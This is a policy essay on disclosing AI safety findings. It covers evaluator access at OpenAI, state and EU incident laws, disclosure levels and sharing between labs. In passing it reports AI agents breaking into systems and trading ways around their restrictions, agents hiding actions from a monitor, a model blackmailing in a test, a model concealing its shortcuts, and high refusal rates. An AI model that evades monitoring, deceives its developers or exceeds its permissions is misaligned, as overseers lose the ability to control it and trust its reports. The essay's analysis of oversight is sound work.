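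Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in the week before 9 October and gave the handling of information as the reason. Both also say they want outside evaluators inside the company and models whose reasoning people can monitor. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which information was involved, who received it or which rule the researchers broke. Its first statement used the word "accessing", which suggests that part of the complaint may be about something they read rather than something they passed on.

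METR might be able to say whether Korbak told it anything he shouldn't have, but METR's *Updates* (2026), which lists its posts up to 5 November, includes none about the dismissals.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Korbak's account is specific, but only the people present could confirm the conversation he describes. OpenAI's account is vague, though an employer can have good legal reasons to say little about people it has dismissed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it more than he is allowed to.

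The effect on OpenAI's remaining staff may not depend much on whether the three broke a rule. Even if they did, their colleagues still don't know what to avoid, so a cautious employee will probably tell evaluators less than the rules permit.

### Why evaluators need unfinished findings

An evaluator who sees only a company's finished report has to accept the company's choice of evidence. The METR and Redwood team instead worked from the raw records of the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, these were more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had used without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice because the data behind their early drafts had gaps. If OpenAI had finished its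 own analysis before letting them in, nobody would have found those gaps in time.

Access also affects how much an evaluator can conclude. In a June progress report on a broader study of AI companies, METR (2026) said that deeper access had let it state how far agents could operate without permission and omit the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

The companies' worries about secrecy are reasonable too. METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October and its findings about OpenAI's monitoring system two days later. One company's ideas could influence what METR's staff say to another, even if nobody deliberately leaks anything. Earlier in 2026, attackers also stole a METR key for using public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) says researchers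 can view transcripts only from models they are authorised to access.

The employee who answers the evaluator's questions has to make the difficult decisions. Suppose an evaluator asks why a monitor missed a dangerous plan, and the honest answer is that an unreleased model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. The evaluator can't judge the risk without knowing this, but a competitor who found out would learn something valuable about the company's next design. The employee may have to decide during the conversation whether to disclose this, before anyone has established that the explanation is correct.

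The evaluator isn't a competitor, so the company can tell it early without losing its lead, provided the evaluator doesn't share the information with competitors.

### Written agreements

A written agreement can settle in advance what an evaluator may see, where it may work and what it may publish. OpenAI made two such arrangements with METR and Redwood in the summer of 2026, one for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and one for testing its system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms of the second.

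| | Hugging Face investigation | Test of the monitoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from each |
| Time on the premises | Six days in July and August | Over about three weeks, 21 July to 11 August |
| What the public received | A 91-page report on 26 August | A broad summary on 22 October |
| What OpenAI could remove | Non-public information | Sensitive information |
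| What evaluators could say about removals | Whether they mattered to the conclusions | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |

OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators testing the monitoring system, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Such precautions let outsiders see sensitive material while making it harder to copy.

But whoever writes the agreement can also limit what the evaluators find. OpenAI confined the Hugging Face investigation to the week of 7–13 July, although the agents had been breaking into systems for about two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole period, but in less depth. In July, METR had proposed that companies log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, The Decoder reported. Companies that agreed to this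 before an incident would have less freedom to choose a convenient scope afterwards.

An agreement between two organisations also doesn't tell an employee how to answer every question. OpenAI describes its policies on sensitive information as clear, but the dismissed researchers evidently didn't find them clear enough, because they asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A list of subjects that staff may discuss freely, with a named person who can quickly rule on the rest, would meet most of that request. Dated written decisions would also give both sides a record to cite in a dispute like Korbak's.

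### Review before release

Companies can also give evaluators extensive access and review their reports before publication, much like coordinated disclosure. In the test of OpenAI's monitoring system, the evaluators found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a full 61-page report and said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. The public summary came out ten weeks after the test ended.

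A company that removes secrets from a report may also remove what embarrasses it. The evaluators of the Hugging Face attack partially guarded against this by stating at the top of their report, which beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reprints, that OpenAI had removed nothing "important to our conclusions" except where noted. Readers could then tell whether the deletions mattered without learning the secrets. In the later summary, the evaluators couldn't disclose removals independently, so readers had less reason to trust it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

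Even the better version can't reveal what the evaluators never saw. It also wouldn't have helped Korbak much, because a company can't review every answer an employee gives during a six-day investigation without badly slowing the investigation. Pre-release review suits written reports and prepared documents, like the material that Balesni says he edited himself. A second reader at OpenAI could have caught anything he missed and shared responsibility for the decision to send the material.

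### Protected channels

Staff also need a way to share information with evaluators without risking their jobs. In an online comment written well before this dispute, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, argued that AI companies should give very clear protection to employees who report safety concerns, even if they disclose confidential information to do so. She also described the informal power companies have over their evaluators. A company can lose interest in working with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly, or fire the critic's colleagues and collaborators.

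Being the official contact doesn't provide that protection by itself. Korbak had the job of talking to METR and, by his account, lost it because of how he did so. A protected channel would need a rule against punishing employees for honest mistakes in what they tell an approved evaluator. OpenAI says it is already "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but it also decides which mistakes were made in good faith. Someone outside the employee's chain of command, and preferably outside the company, would have to be able to read the messages and judge whether a mistake was honest.

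The protection needn't cover telling a journalist or a competitor, and the evaluator would still have to keep the information confidential. Protection this narrow would leave the company's trade secrets fairly safe, but it would do little to get a finding to the public, since the evaluator would usually still need the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI has continued to make arrangements with evaluators since the dismissals. It said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with several of them, and by early December Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) appeared on a page announcing a pilot "towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI". In September, OpenAI had said it was working on a framework for when and how to share incidents of AI misbehaviour, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 472*. Outside researchers had by then discovered that agents apparently belonging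 to OpenAI had left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions.

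## Laws and proposals on when safety findings must be disclosed

Since January 2026, California has required AI companies to report the most serious safety incidents by a set deadline. New York and Illinois will have shorter deadlines from January 2027. The European Union sets its own deadlines in a voluntary code. These rules mainly cover accidents, so most research findings fall outside them.

### What counts as an incident

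California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and this leads to death or injury.
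2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as by helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

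Safety researchers are most likely to come across the fourth kind of incident, but the law excludes deception that appears in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which is how researchers usually study deceptive models. Anthropic wouldn't have to report its 2025 test in which Claude resorted to blackmail, for example. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since a company that had to report every alarming test result might run fewer tests. But a company can therefore know from its own experiments that a model is prone to deceive it and have no incident to report until the model does so in ordinary use.

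Most of the findings that AI companies disclosed or withheld in 2026 probably don't qualify either. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems but, by Google's account, did no harm, and a break-in alone doesn't qualify. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning made a model hide its shortcuts, but nothing published suggests that this raised the risk of a catastrophe. Somebody could do enormous damage by exploiting the weaknesses in encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic found, but finding a weakness isn't itself an incident.

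A finding can still become public under another part of the law. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. That summary might include a test that revealed deception. The company doesn't have to explain its methods, and the deadline depends on the release date, however long ago the company made the discovery.

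### Deadlines and recipients

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy California's definition of an incident almost word for word. They differ mainly in how long a company has to report one.

| | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
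| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours after establishing the incident or having good reason to believe in it | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours after having good reason to believe in the incident | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| European code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |

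In all three states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The event that starts the reporting period matters as much as the number of days allowed. Suppose that on a Monday an engineer notices that an AI agent has deleted some monitoring records during ordinary work. By Wednesday her team has good reason to believe that the agent did this to avoid detection and that the danger is serious enough to require a report, but the team needs another two weeks to be sure. In New York the report is due that Saturday. In California the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the team was sure, making the report due a month after the engineer first saw the problem.

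New York and Illinois require companies to report some findings before they have finished checking them. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies not to assume they can wait until an investigation ends. If a report turns out to be wrong, the company can file an amended one, and the mistake does the company little harm because the first report is confidential.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A company can therefore warn the authorities without revealing the finding to its rivals. But the laws provide for officials to share the reports only with other parts of government, so a rival whose model has the same fault may never learn of it.

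The European deadlines are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's underlying rules since August 2026. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

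The European code handles uncertainty much as New York does. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two-day deadline also applies if there is reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption. A company that lacks some of the facts must say so and report the rest, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The report must also include any pattern of near misses that seems connected to the incident, but near misses alone don't require a report.

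A break-in by an AI agent may fit the European list better than the American one, because a serious cybersecurity breach can count under the European list even if it causes neither a death nor a billion dollars of damage. This is uncertain, because the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unsettled, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*.

Uncertain research findings are more likely to matter under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that follow the code send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before putting it on the market. They are expected to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A worrying experimental result could require an update even if nobody has been hurt.

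### Redactions, audits and whistleblowers

The state laws let companies redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Whether a company withheld something to protect its lead or to prevent harm is usually hard to tell from outside, and these descriptions give readers the company's stated reason, though readers still have to trust that it is true.

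Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California for having no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read published documents unredacted, though the company may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested something similar as an alternative to firm commitments.

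Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether a company has published and followed its safety framework, described its risk assessments and met the related duties. None of these requires the company to publish a new detector or training method, so the audit won't show what share of its safety research the company keeps to itself. The audit also doesn't cover the law's separate section on reporting incidents.

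California protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the report is true. If an employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

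These protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. They don't mention outside evaluators, so they would have given Tomek Korbak little protection if, as he says, OpenAI dismissed him over how he talked to METR. He might have a claim if he could show that OpenAI instead fired him for warning his managers about a catastrophic risk. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has no whistleblower section.

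### What a voluntary promise achieved

Before these laws, the public had to rely on companies' promises to publish. In July 2023 Google and other AI companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also promised to be open about how it managed severe risks.

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a safety report. Google called the release experimental and said the documentation would follow when the model became generally available. It published a six-page model card (a brief version of a system card) on 16 April and a more detailed one on 28 April. That August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promise it made in Seoul.

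Google did eventually publish, and the promise gave its critics a standard to hold it to. But people had been using the model for three weeks before they could read even the short card, too late for it to help them decide whether to start. Because the promise didn't define a release, Google could argue that the report wasn't due yet.

California's law leaves less room for that argument. A company must publish its report no later than the day it makes a new model available to others. The only relevant exception is for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which would be hard to claim for a chatbot open to ordinary subscribers. The penalty is at most a million dollars per violation, which is trivial for a company of Google's size, so bad publicity may still be the stronger reason to publish on time. A clear deadline makes it easier for critics to show that a company has missed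 it.

### The disclosure ladder

None of these laws sets rules for how a researcher should handle a finding that isn't an incident. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of conduct for such cases, partly because outsiders seldom check safety claims. In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample was very small, and Navaie coded the papers alone.

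The code separates openness about evidence from openness about capability. Drug companies, for example, publish trial plans and side effects without publishing how they make the drug. An AI lab could likewise show how it tested a safety method without revealing everything that would help a rival build a better model. Navaie sets out four levels of disclosure.

One can test these laws and proposals on a finding that helps both oversight and performance. Suppose a lab discovers an internal signal that appears when its model is about to confidently give a wrong answer. A detector that reads the signal can warn users, and the lab can also use the signal in training to make the model more accurate.

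| Level | What the lab releases | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, tests and overall results | The detector's error rates, the test questions and a version for a small open model |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without details that would increase capability | A paper that leaves out where the signal is in the large model |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | The full detector, for an evaluator who checks the error rates |
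| L3, delayed release | The fact that something exists and why it is restricted, with the rest later | The training method, to be reconsidered in six months |

The lab can use all four levels for different parts of one finding, because L2 limits who sees the material and L3 limits when they see it.

The lab might have a safety reason for delaying the training method as well as a commercial one. A model trained on the signal might learn to suppress it without becoming more accurate, much as Google's model stopped mentioning its shortcuts, and the detector would then stop working. The lab could use the six months to test whether this happens, but it should publish a warning about the risk at once in case others train on the signal too.

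Evidence is harder to separate from capability for the detector itself. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The detector flags 80 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones. If the lab has the model retry the flagged questions, and this corrects half of the 80 without spoiling any right answers, errors fall from 100 to 60. So anyone with the detector can improve the model without knowing the training method. Even from the published error rates, rivals would learn that such a signal exists and is worth looking for.

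The lab must therefore decide whether the benefit to oversight outweighs the help to its competitors. In this case it probably does, because a model that makes fewer confident mistakes is also safer for its users. The ladder helps the lab avoid keeping the whole finding secret just because one part is valuable.

Navaie also proposes a procedure for deciding what to withhold. A committee that includes an independent reviewer would describe who could misuse the material and how, estimate the harm, consider safer ways to share it, choose a level, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Its members would sign a public log entry, and outsiders could appeal to a new committee. Researchers could keep a restriction in place indefinitely only if someone defended it by name.

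The procedure doesn't fit commercial secrets well. Navaie allows labs to use the ladder to protect those too, but the committee's form covers only misuse. A lab that wanted to keep a lead would have to admit that it had no misuse threat to report, or invent one. The form should cover commercial reasons separately. Rivals can also get a hint from a public log entry, as they may have from Google's proof about its quantum circuits, so the committee needs some freedom to keep entries vague.

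### Reproducible safety claims at NeurIPS

Scientific conferences could enforce disclosure rules by refusing to treat unsupported claims as established. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose this for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They point out that other researchers can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition experiment, but can hardly ever rerun the tests behind a claim that a powerful model is safe to release.

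Authors would have to list each safety claim in their paper, state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and say who can see the evidence. Claims with public evidence would count in full. If publishing the evidence would be dangerous, a confidential panel could examine it and state publicly whether the evidence was adequate. If the panel couldn't see the evidence either, the authors could mention the claim only as background and couldn't use it to argue that the model was safe to release.

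Some tests are too dangerous to release, such as those that measure how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that qualified outsiders can still check such evidence without making it public. Medical ethics boards read confidential patient data, and cleared experts review classified research. In their invented example, a lab claims that its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel would see the prompts, the scoring rules and the reasons for the threshold, while the public would see a summary. The lab also says that 90 days of monitoring showed no rise in incidents, but this would count only as context.

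This is a good answer for most dangerous tests, and it resembles the access that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research. Its weakness is scale, because the pilot would review at most five papers a year. The panel would have five to seven people who hadn't worked with the authors in the previous five years, and few people know enough about both weapons and language models to serve on it.

Labs could also avoid the rule by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs want the prestige of peer review, but Anthropic already publishes much of its best-known interpretability work on its own website, and companies usually use system cards to justify releasing models. The rule would therefore have little direct effect on the claims that matter most. It could still help if regulators or journalists began asking why a system card didn't meet the standard of a conference paper. NeurIPS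 could try the first stage soon, since a list of claims and test conditions would take little work and needs no secret panel.

### Models used only inside companies

A company can use a model internally for months before the public hears of it, as happened with the unreleased models that found weaknesses in encryption. Internal use doesn't count as deployment under the state laws, so it doesn't require a public report. Instead, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's current guidance gives them until 30 days after each quarter ends, according to National Law Review, so officials might not learn of an assessment made early in a quarter until almost four months later.

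Some people want earlier disclosure. In 2024 the policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that a lab should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Apollo Research suggested in 2025 that companies tell governments and other selected parties about their internal systems and how they use them.

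Ball and Kokotajlo's rule would let outsiders prepare for a capability before it reached customers or other labs copied it. The announcements could also attract competitors and thieves. Ball and Kokotajlo allowed for government involvement where national security was at stake. For a dangerous capability, it seems better to tell officials and an independent evaluator at once and the public a little later, on a date fixed in advance. Quarterly summaries are too slow when a model can find serious weaknesses in days.

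### Sharing between laboratories

State officials may not pass an incident report to other developers, but developers can share such information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. If one lab finds a way around its safeguards that probably works on other models, it can warn the others before anyone writes a paper.

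Sharing findings only among Forum members is the quickest way to reach the people who can repair a shared flaw. It also suits uncertain findings, because the other labs can test them on their own models. But university researchers, small safety groups and developers outside the Forum don't hear of the findings. They can't point out mistakes, as outsiders did with the early work on sparse autoencoders, or tell whether members acted on a warning.

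In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and they published the results together on 27 August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, while o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes.

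A company has little reason to look for embarrassing faults in its own product, but a rival has a reason to. The two companies also had a reason to be fair, because each was about to publish a report on the other's models. Outsiders could read about the faults and the methods, whereas they can't read warnings sent through the Forum.

The exercise was also limited to models already on sale, and neither company could examine the other's training or internal records. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out, so part of the report described models the company was already replacing. For an urgent flaw, a delay of that length would be acceptable only if the other labs had received a private warning first. The Forum's members could combine the two approaches by warning one another immediately and agreeing at the same time on a publication date, as in coordinated disclosure. They would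 extend the date only for flaws that somebody is still repairing.
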